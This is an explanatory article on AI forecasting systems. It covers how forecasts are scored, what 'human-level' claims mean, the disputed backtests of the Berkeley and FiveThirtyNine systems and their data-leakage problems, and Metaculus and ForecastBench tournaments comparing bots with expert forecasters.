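# AI forecasting as a tool for better judgment: research, startups and disputes

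## What judgmental forecasting is and why people want machines to do it

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of future events by weighing the evidence case by case. Statistical forecasting instead fits a model to a long series of past data and extrapolates from it, which works well where data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. Many questions that matter to governments and companies have no such series. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years. Forecasters have to estimate that from history, knowledge of the subject, rough arithmetic and intuition.

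Since 2024, researchers and companies have built systems that use a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to estimate the probability of future events from news articles. They hope that cheap forecasts will lead to better decisions. This requires the forecasts to be accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will make better decisions because of them.

A question about Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, shows what the task involves. It is one of 48,754 that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected from five forecasting platforms for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. SpaceX received its launch licence on 14 April 2023. A frozen valve stopped the launch planned for 17 April, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote that the company would try again in a few days. The question opened the same day: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday,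 May 1st, 2023?" Its resolution criteria, the rules that settle the answer, required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. Starship lifted off on 20 April, and the question resolved Yes ten days before it was due to close.

The criteria matter because, under this wording, a rocket that blew up on the pad would have counted as a No, but one that blew up shortly after leaving it would have counted as a Yes. A forecaster on 17 April therefore had to estimate how long a valve repair takes, how often a second attempt also slips, and how many attempts would fit into thirteen days, but not whether the flight would succeed.

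### How to score a probability

Suppose a forecaster had settled on 80%. Starship flew, but that alone does not show that 80% was a good answer, since 60% and 99% also pointed the right way. Forecasters therefore score many answers and take the average. The usual measure is the Brier score:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

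The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting platform Metaculus starts with a simpler rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. A person who believes 80% can expect 0.68 points for saying 80% and 0.80 points for saying 100%, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same person can expect 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if an honest answer gets the best expected score.

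A little algebra shows both why this works and where the Brier score misleads. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

An honest and skilled forecaster can bring the first term down to zero, but can't reduce the second, which depends only on the question. A perfect forecaster still averages 0.25 on coin flips, where p is 0.5, and 0.0475 on whether a twenty-sided die will show a given number, where p is 0.05. Two equally good forecasters can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of about five because they answered different questions.

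So scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared. On the test questions that Halawi and colleagues chose, the combined forecasts of people on competitive platforms scored 0.149. On the questions that Karger and colleagues chose, the median answer of ordinary members of the public scored 0.121. Because the questions were different, the public's better score does not show that novices beat practised forecasters.

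Mixing easy and hard questions in one test causes a related problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, although the first would be more useful to anyone who wants warnings of disasters.

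Some researchers adjust the Brier score for question difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score and adds back the average difficulty, so a good answer to a hard question earns more credit. The adjusted score is only as reliable as the difficulty estimates. Readers also have to check which scale a paper uses. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), for example, uses a variant that runs from 0 to 2, which gives the same forecasts larger scores.

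Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred does. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is clearly more useful, but it looks badly calibrated because one in five of the 10% predictions came true. The second forecaster does get a better Brier score, but only slightly (about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

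### What "human level" can mean

A claim that a machine forecasts at human level depends heavily on which humans it refers to. The least demanding standard is the general public. For ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through a paid-survey site and Facebook advertisements and gave each of them 20 questions and about an hour. They scored the median of roughly 49 answers to each question, which is harder to beat than a typical individual because the median discards most wild guesses. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the public's score on one selection of ForecastBench questions as 0.145 by the median and 0.159 by the mean (lower is better).

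A crowd forecast combines the forecasts of all participants on a platform. These people chose to take part, and many have practice at forecasting. Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold, participants bet on outcomes, and the price serves as the crowd forecast. For example, a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens and trades at 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%.

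Crowds are hard to beat, even for their own best members. A Metaculus employee tested this in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. For each question, he or she combined only the forecasts of the 5 to 30 participants with the best past records. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, this select group did worse on average than the whole crowd. This may be partly because a large crowd keeps updating while a small group's forecasts go stale, so the result is weaker evidence of what a few experts could do if someone paid them to keep updating.

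Some people, however, forecast unusually well. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in which teams put probabilities on the same geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the win to training against common biases, teamwork, better methods of combining forecasts, and putting the best performers together in elite teams. Those performers became known as superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that now sells their forecasts, reports in *Superforecasters* (2021) that they routinely placed in the top 2% for accuracy and were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

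"Superforecaster" is also that company's registered trademark, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites this in explaining why it dropped the word for its own human experts. Metaculus selects and pays a separate group, its Pro forecasters. In July 2026, it said that every Pro had forecast on at least 176 resolved questions and ranked, by its own estimate, in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform.

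A single superforecaster is a different standard from several combined. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that in recent studies "superforecaster level" tends to mean the combined forecast of experts. In ForecastBench, the median of 39 superforecasters, with about eight answers per question, scored 0.096, while the public scored 0.121. The comparison is fair because both groups were scored on the same 200 questions.

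Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally argue with each other and revise. The complaint about working alone is somewhat overstated, since Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. The complaint about updating is harder to answer, because nine days leave little time for news to arrive.

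How well an AI system appears to forecast can depend on what it is compared with. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Metaculus Pros finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, by a margin that could easily be chance. In that season's individual ranking, only four of the ten Pros beat every AI system. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* scored slightly better than the superforecaster median on ForecastBench, but trailed the market price on a harder set of questions.

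### The case for automation

Human forecasts of this quality are slow and expensive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Prediction markets are free to consult, but they cover a small sample of questions of general interest, and their resolution can depend on technicalities. Institutions do buy human forecasts. Metaculus, for example, supplied the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with monthly reports of Pro forecasts on respiratory disease through a season. Monthly reports are slow for an outbreak, although the Pros updated their forecasts in between.

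ForecastBench sought forecasts on pairs of events, such as a recession together with a record high in the stock market, but left them out of its human survey because expert forecasters are expensive. Its bank of 6,435 questions yields more than six million such pairs. Pairs matter because they lead to conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. A minister choosing between two policies would find the chance of a recession under each policy much more useful than the overall chance. No team of people could answer such questions in bulk.

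A language model can produce a forecast on almost any subject in seconds, for anyone who asks. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, made the boldest case for automated forecasting when it released a forecasting bot in September 2024. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) imagined such bots giving probabilities to policymakers who want an impartial view. They also imagined probabilities appearing beside social media posts and in news stories, so that a reader of an article about a bill would see how likely it was to become law. They hoped that a neutral source of forecasts would temper polarised arguments. But they warned that people may trust a machine's forecasts too readily, that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, and that focusing on likely outcomes can lead people to neglect unlikely disasters.

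Halawi and colleagues add that most human forecasts come with little or no explanation, while a model can write out its reasons. That would help a decision-maker check the argument before acting on it. But the written reasons may not be what produced the forecast. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that such systems can reach conclusions their earlier steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to notice before anyone knows the outcome.

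The same survey finds no proof that language models forecast series of numbers more accurately than specialised statistical models do. Language models look more promising for judgmental forecasting, where the evidence is in words. A policy announcement or a report of an outbreak, for example, can change the outlook before any figures change.

A language model on its own is poorly equipped for judgmental forecasting because its knowledge stops where its training data ends. Developers therefore put the model inside a scaffold, a program that makes it search for news, reason in steps and produce several forecasts, which the program combines. Halawi and colleagues built an early and influential scaffold.

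Before 2024 the results were poor. On Autocast, a 2022 collection of questions from forecasting competitions, the first systems answered 65.4% of questions correctly, while the human crowd answered 92.8% correctly. On a question set compiled by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4 without a scaffold or news had a Brier score of 0.208, where lower is better. That was closer to the 0.25 earned by always guessing fifty-fifty than to the crowd's 0.149.

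The evidence that machines have since caught up comes from backtests, live tournaments and systems that people already use. In a backtest, a system "predicts" events that have already been decided, using only information from before the outcome. Live tournaments have machines and people forecast the same open questions. Most of the early claims rested on backtests, which give results within days.

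## Tests on questions already resolved: the Halawi system and the FiveThirtyNine claim

In February 2024, Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published what they believed was the first automated forecasting system to come near the accuracy of a human crowd. Its scaffold follows the steps a careful human forecaster would take.

### How the Halawi system works

The system first writes search queries. A model that writes queries straight from the question tends to search for the obvious, such as polls for an election. Halawi and colleagues therefore also had the model split each question into sub-questions and write queries from those. For an election, these led to searches on campaign finance, the economy and geopolitical events. The system sends both sets of queries to two news services.

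Many of the retrieved articles are irrelevant. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than GPT-4, rates each one from its title and first 250 words, and the program drops those with low ratings. GPT-3.5 then summarises the rest, and GPT-4 makes the forecast from the 15 most relevant summaries.

Following fixed steps in the prompt, GPT-4 restates the question and adds background, lists reasons why the answer might be yes or no, weighs them by importance, and gives a first probability. It then checks whether that probability is over- or underconfident, considering how often similar events have happened.

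The researchers also trained a second version of GPT-4 on examples of good forecasting. They generated 73,632 written forecasts on older questions and kept only those that scored better than the crowd. On its own, this rule would have encouraged overconfidence, since a bold guess that happens to be right easily beats the crowd. So they also discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, and trained the model to answer with the average of its own number and the crowd's. The two filters left 13,253 examples, and the researchers could afford to train on 6,000 of them.

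For each question, the system collects three forecasts from ordinary GPT-4, using three different prompts, and three from the trained version. It combines the six with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers.

### What "approaching human level" meant

All 914 test questions opened after 1 June 2023, when the models' training data had already ended. For each question, the system made forecasts as of up to five dates, using only articles published by each date. To check that the models had not been trained on later news, the researchers asked them about 20 major events from the summer of 2023, and the models answered none correctly.

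The system's Brier score was 0.179, about halfway between 0.208 for the best model without a scaffold and 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). Most of the gain came from news. The score was 0.186 without the specially trained model and 0.206 without the news as well, so the elaborate reasoning prompt added almost nothing by itself.

"Approaching human level" therefore means approaching the crowd, which is a harder standard than a typical forecaster. The system may well have been better than many individuals in that crowd, but the researchers did not test this. It still trailed the crowd by 0.03. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, pointed out in September 2024 that Halawi and colleagues call a smaller difference, 0.02, "a large margin" when comparing models with random guessing.

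The researchers also looked for conditions in which the system did better. On an earlier set of questions, it compared best with the crowd when the crowd was unsure, when the question had opened recently, and when the search found plenty of articles. They then applied these conditions to the test set:

| Forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
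| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three dates only | 84% | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The claim that the system sometimes beats the crowd rests on the bottom row, which is weak evidence. Both scores are close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, and the difference is a little over 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. The system's advantage when the crowd was unsure also shrank, from 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246 on the earlier set of questions to 0.238 against 0.240 on the test set. And the rule depends on knowing the crowd's forecast, so nobody can use it to decide when to trust the system on a question that no crowd has answered.

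The last column is more encouraging, because an average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146 on the full test, slightly better than the crowd alone. The system's forecasts evidently contained some information that the crowd's lacked, even though they were less accurate overall.

The system lagged partly because it hedged, rarely giving very low probabilities even when the evidence had become decisive. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge.

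### The claim for FiveThirtyNine

The Center for AI Safety made a much stronger claim on 8 September 2024. Its bot, FiveThirtyNine, was simpler than the Berkeley system. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, with a search engine and a carefully written prompt, without special training. The bot searches for articles, summarises the facts, and weighs reasons for and against. It then corrects for the news media's bias towards negative and sensational stories, estimates a tentative probability and checks it.

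FiveThirtyNine's developers tested the bot on 177 questions from Metaculus. It got 87.7% of them right, give or take 1.4 points, and the crowd got 87.0%. They argued that the bot was superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds are better than nearly all individuals.

One dispute is whether a system that only matches the crowd should be called superhuman. FutureSearch proposed that a superhuman forecaster should consistently beat the crowd on a large, random selection of questions from a good platform. A reader objected that this was too strict, because the crowd already outperforms almost everyone in it. FutureSearch replied that a few dedicated people do about as well as the crowd. Another reader observed that crowd forecasts are accurate partly because they are up to date. A bot that reads today's news may match the crowd for the same reason, which would be useful but would not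 show superhuman judgment.

The other dispute is whether the bot matched the crowd. A lead of 0.7 points on 177 questions amounts to about one question. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, since it usually counts only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%.

The Brier scores were close too, and which side came out ahead depended on a correction called Platt scaling. This adjusts the forecasts of someone who is habitually too cautious or too bold. It turns a probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and changes them as follows:

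new odds = c × (old odds)ᵃ

If a is greater than 1 and c is 1, every forecast moves away from 50%. With a = √3, for example, 60% becomes 67%, 85% becomes 95%, and 20% becomes 8%. This improves forecasts that are on the correct side of 50% but too cautious, as language models' forecasts often are, and worsens those on the wrong side.

According to *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, Platt scaling improved FiveThirtyNine's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The crowd's forecasts, which were not rescaled, scored 0.0952, so the bot was slightly behind the crowd before scaling and slightly ahead after it. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been rescaled too.

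### The case against it

Critics also doubted that the test had excluded information from after the forecast dates. FiveThirtyNine used date limits to find articles from before each forecast, but web pages often change after their stated publication date. When a critic searched for "Israel attack on Iran", the topic of one of the team's own example questions, with a cutoff of 1 October 2023, the top result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The critic later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when a page was last updated, but such tags are not always reliable.

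Search rankings can also leak information about later events, even when every article is old, and a filter that looks for later dates in the text would not detect this. A search engine ranks pages using data collected since they were published, so articles that turned out to matter may rank higher. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 outbreak, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

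GPT-4o itself was another possible source of leaked answers. Phan and colleagues took its training data to end in October 2023, but Danny Halawi, the lead author of the Berkeley paper, found that it had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives late that month, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus data. Paleka and colleagues got GPT-4o to give the date of a mid-November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping by telling it that its knowledge cutoff was that month. They caution that the date may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing in October the possibility of a visit.

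Halawi then ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 new questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. This is the most damaging result, because the two had scored almost the same on the original questions. Halawi, who developed a rival system, ran the test informally and posted it on social media, and a different mix of questions could account for some of the change. But a gap of 0.054 is very hard to reconcile with the claim of parity.

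Phan and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that the bot did badly on very recent events and on questions about to resolve, answered even nonsensical questions, and was sometimes inconsistent. They said they were claiming crowd-level accuracy, not superiority in every respect. In later online discussions, the team maintained that it had screened out leaks more carefully than critics assumed, and Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, stood by the word "superhuman". Metaculus invited the team to settle the dispute by entering the bot in a live tournament.

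### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some users found errors in FiveThirtyNine's forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. One asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, and it gave a probability of 35%. It gave 30% for both 2040 and 2050. These answers can't all be right, because the later deadlines include the years before 2030 and so can't have a lower probability. Leaked information can't hide this kind of error, because the check only compares the forecasts with each other.

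Newer systems still make such mistakes because they usually answer each question separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 by asking it related questions alongside each original one: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next. They then trained a small model to revise all the forecasts in a group together, using the reasons given for each. This cut violations of the rules of probability by 82–90%, depending on the rule, and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

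When the researchers adjusted the numbers until they were consistent, without using the reasons, the contradictions disappeared but the Brier score improved by only 2.8%, compared with 9.3% for the full method. Two contradictory forecasts can't both be right, but the contradiction alone isn't enough to determine which one to change. Platt scaling made the Brier score 1.7% worse in this test and harmed consistency more. Violations rose by 28% where probabilities should add up to 100%, and by 5% where one event implies another.

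### FutureSearch's review

FutureSearch reviewed four papers that claimed human-level or superhuman forecasting, including those on FiveThirtyNine and the Berkeley system. It declared a conflict of interest because much of its own work would be obsolete if simple programs built around a language model could forecast this well. It withdrew one criticism of FiveThirtyNine after readers showed that FutureSearch had misread the method.

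Its strongest criticism concerned *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, in which Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) combined forecasts from 12 language models on just 31 questions. They treated the models and the human crowd as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so someone who scored 0.25 by answering 50% to every question would also have counted as equivalent.

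In *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024), Hsieh and colleagues compared their system's forecasts with prices on the prediction market Manifold from 15 April 2024. The system made its forecasts after that date, again relying on Google's date limits. FutureSearch examined a sample of the system's reasoning and found that it had invented the historical frequencies it used.

FutureSearch thought the Berkeley paper was by far the best of the four and objected mainly to how it presented the results. It concluded that AI systems could already be better than average or even experienced forecasters, but that probably none was close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users. It based this partly on its own tests, which it admitted were not rigorous enough for a paper. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) largely accepted the criticism, attributing the inflated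 claims to contaminated data in some cases and to definitions of "human level" that were easy to meet in others.

### What a backtest can show

Paleka and colleagues found that even in the more careful Berkeley test, at least 3.8% of the questions gave away their answers to anyone who knew it was a backtest. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The researchers already had an answer in early 2024, and a no could not be final until 2036, so the answer had to be yes. The effect was probably small. If 3.8% of the test questions had this flaw and the system had answered all of them perfectly, its average score on the rest would have been about 0.186, compared with 0.179 on the full set. Paleka and colleagues stress that they have no proof that leaks inflated any published score, but they say readers can't rule it out.

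Later researchers have tried to measure the leaks. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten copies of a model research a question independently and a supervising model runs further searches to settle their disagreements. The team checked 502 search results by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results contained information from after the forecast date. As a worst-case test, they then replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had several suspicious results. The Brier score, measured before the final corrections, rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

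On questions from ForecastBench, the finished system scored 0.1076, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.1110, though the difference could be chance. As with FiveThirtyNine, the system was ahead only after a statistical correction called Platt scaling. The best version without it scored 0.1125. However, the researchers took the strength of the correction from earlier work instead of fitting it to the test, and they also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' predictions. The system stayed ahead even when they chose the setting that suited the superforecasters best. This answers the objection FutureSearch had raised about FiveThirtyNine.

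Heavily traded prediction markets were harder to match. On 322 such questions, each forecast at five dates, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106. A combination that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106. The researchers also tried questions that were still open, so the answers could not have leaked. The system scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, but only 64 of the questions had closed in time to count. In a different comparison from the same year, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that on 464 Metaculus questions the best models appeared to beat the crowd but were still clearly behind a group of experts.

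Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, built stronger defences against leaks into BLF, a system that keeps a short written summary of the evidence with a current probability and revises both after each search. The search engine filters results by date, and a second model removes any that mention events after the cutoff. The data tools return only figures from before the cutoff, and the program blocks pages likely to contain the answer. In an audit, 21 of the 1,375 results that reached the forecaster (1.5%) still contained leaks.

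Murphy also measured the effect of a complete failure of these defences by letting the system search up to the present day. Its Brier score on prediction-market questions fell from about 0.025 to 0.008, so a badly leaking backtest can make a forecaster look about three times as good as it is.

With the defences in place and access to the market price, BLF beat the market on these questions, scoring about 0.022 against 0.034. A version without access to the price scored about 0.052, well behind the market. This fits the results from Berkeley and Bridgewater. In all three backtests, AI improved on a crowd's forecast when combined with it, but did worse than the crowd or a busy market when used alone.

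A frozen archive prevents leaks more reliably than filtering the live web. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine small models a fixed archive of Reddit posts and let them read only those written before the forecast date. Reading the posts improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine, so the benefit of search does not come only from leaks. The posts helped where people had discussed the event in advance and hurt where there was only speculation. The measured benefit is probably too high, because the researchers selected questions partly by how strongly the earlier posts supported what eventually happened.

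Backtests are most trustworthy for comparing versions of the same system on the same questions, since any leaks are likely to affect both versions. Murphy used such a comparison to show that removing web search hurt performance more than removing the written summary. Backtests are much less suited to proving that a machine equals the best human forecasters, because the differences are often smaller than the effect a few leaks might have. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing final claims on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but this is slow. Murphy notes that ForecastBench accepts only two versions of a system every fortnight and takes 50 days to report the scores.

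## Live tournaments against human forecasters

Live tournaments use questions that are still open, so AI systems can't find the answers with a search engine or have learned them in training. This avoids the leaks that make backtests hard to trust. The systems could still copy other people's forecasts, so the organisers have to hide those.

Metaculus has run live tournaments since mid-2024, first as AI Benchmarking and now as FutureEval. Developers enter forecasting bots to compete for prizes, and a team of Pro forecasters answers some of the same questions.

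### How Metaculus compares bots with Pros

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it to the bots 90 minutes later. In the end, 297 questions counted, including whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March and what a gallon of petrol would cost in the United States in April.

Metaculus chose 99 of these questions, largely at random, for ten Pros to answer. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see what the Pros had said.

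Metaculus then compared the Pros with a team of ten bots. Choosing the ten that did best on the shared questions would have rewarded luck, so it chose the ten that did best on the other 198. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score compares the two teams:

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. A positive score means the bots did better, and zero means the teams did equally well.

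Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 75%. If it happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't happen, the teams gave 40% and 25% to the actual outcome, and the score is 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about +47. If 75% was the right probability, the bots would average about −5 on questions like this.

The formula is the difference between two logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Metaculus notes that a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

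### The results so far

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

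The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. Metaculus points out that the uncertainty intervals were wide enough for the true score to have been about −15 throughout. By spring 2026 the gap had almost disappeared: the bots typically put about 1% less probability than the Pros on what happened, compared with about 18% less in April–June 2025. The series has no comparison with Pros between those two seasons, so it can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

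The Pros finished ahead in both 2026 seasons, but their leads were too small to show that they were the better team. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

These results don't prove that the teams are equal either. The spring result is compatible with a true Pro lead of almost 5 points, which is what the bots in the example above would lose by forecasting 60% when the correct probability was 75%. The summer result is compatible with a slightly larger lead. Showing that the difference is close to zero would take many more questions.

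In spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Bolder forecasts alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the Pros were the better forecasters. If one team says 95% and the other 90%, the bolder team gains about 5 points when the event happens and loses about 69 when it doesn't. It could win nine questions out of ten and still lose overall.

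The individual rankings favour the Pros more than the team comparison does. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts helped the bots more, perhaps because each Pro could already draw on the others' forecasts. The individual rankings are also less reliable, because with so many competitors, luck will put some in the wrong order.

The spring bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on numeric questions. There were only nine multiple-choice and 27 numeric questions, so these results are weak evidence of where bots are strongest.

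### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. Metaculus entered simple bots that searched for news and gave a language model one standard prompt. They placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in autumn 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These rankings overstate how well the bots did, because many people answered only a few questions. Among participants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bots ranked from slightly to well below the middle, according to Metaculus (2026).

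Specialised bots have done better. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points to the top human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) describes these standings as a sign that AI is now close to the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

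Luck can strongly affect rankings based on fifty questions. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten when Alexander checked the summer standings. Alexander thought the best people and the best bots were too close to rank, though bots might be slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. A Preseen bot had recently beaten every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus competition on financial questions.

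### What made the bots better

Metaculus found that the Pros and the best bot were both well calibrated in late 2024. The Pros' advantage came from being better at distinguishing events that would happen, to which they gave higher probabilities, from those that wouldn't. Improving at this takes better evidence or better reasoning, which statistical corrections can't provide.

Stronger language models provided much of the improvement. In the same season, Metaculus ran four bots that were identical except for their model, and the newer models were more accurate. In early 2025, a simple bot built on OpenAI's o1 won the bot tournament. In spring 2026, Metaculus also compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. The bot that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs.

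Scaffolds began to matter more once most developers were using the best available models. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple bot running the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress, with a range of roughly six to twelve. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because luck likely accounts for part of the top five bots' lead in any tournament.

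By spring 2026, the best simple bot had fallen to 18th of 173. Scaffolds account for only part of the drop, because Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season while other developers could switch to newer models. The best simple bot used GPT-5.1, but nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4.

Prize winners also tended to use more research services. Among 39 developers who answered a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, winners used an average of 1.75 services and the others used one. No single service was consistently better, so the benefit may come from finding articles that another service missed. But only ten of the 39 had not won a prize, and developers who pay for several services may also take more care over the rest of their work.

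Most winners combined several forecasts for each question, and Metaculus found that combining forecasts from different bots also helped. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because the extra bots were weaker. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Some developers stopped their bots from giving probabilities very close to 0% or 100%. Among prize winners, those who did this tended to score higher, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Bots sometimes misread an open question as already settled and answer with near certainty, and one such mistake can cancel a season of small gains.

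### The parity claim on ForecastBench

ForecastBench also uses open questions, but it compares people and machines less directly than Metaculus does. It has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events.

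ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while today's AI systems answer new ones. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions with an estimated difficulty of 0.16, and an AI system scored 0.07 on questions with an estimated difficulty of 0.13. They would rank equally because each score is 0.06 below its difficulty estimate. If the newer questions were easier than estimated, the system would rank too high.

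AI systems improved quickly on this adjusted scale. In late 2025, the best one trailed the superforecasters by about 0.02, and a straight-line projection put parity at around November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably already caught up.

The highest-ranked system came from the company Cassi AI. Like the Berkeley system of 2024, it splits each question into sub-questions, searches for up-to-date information and keeps the most relevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. The similarity suggests that much of the progress since 2024 came from better models, although Cassi has also refined its method.

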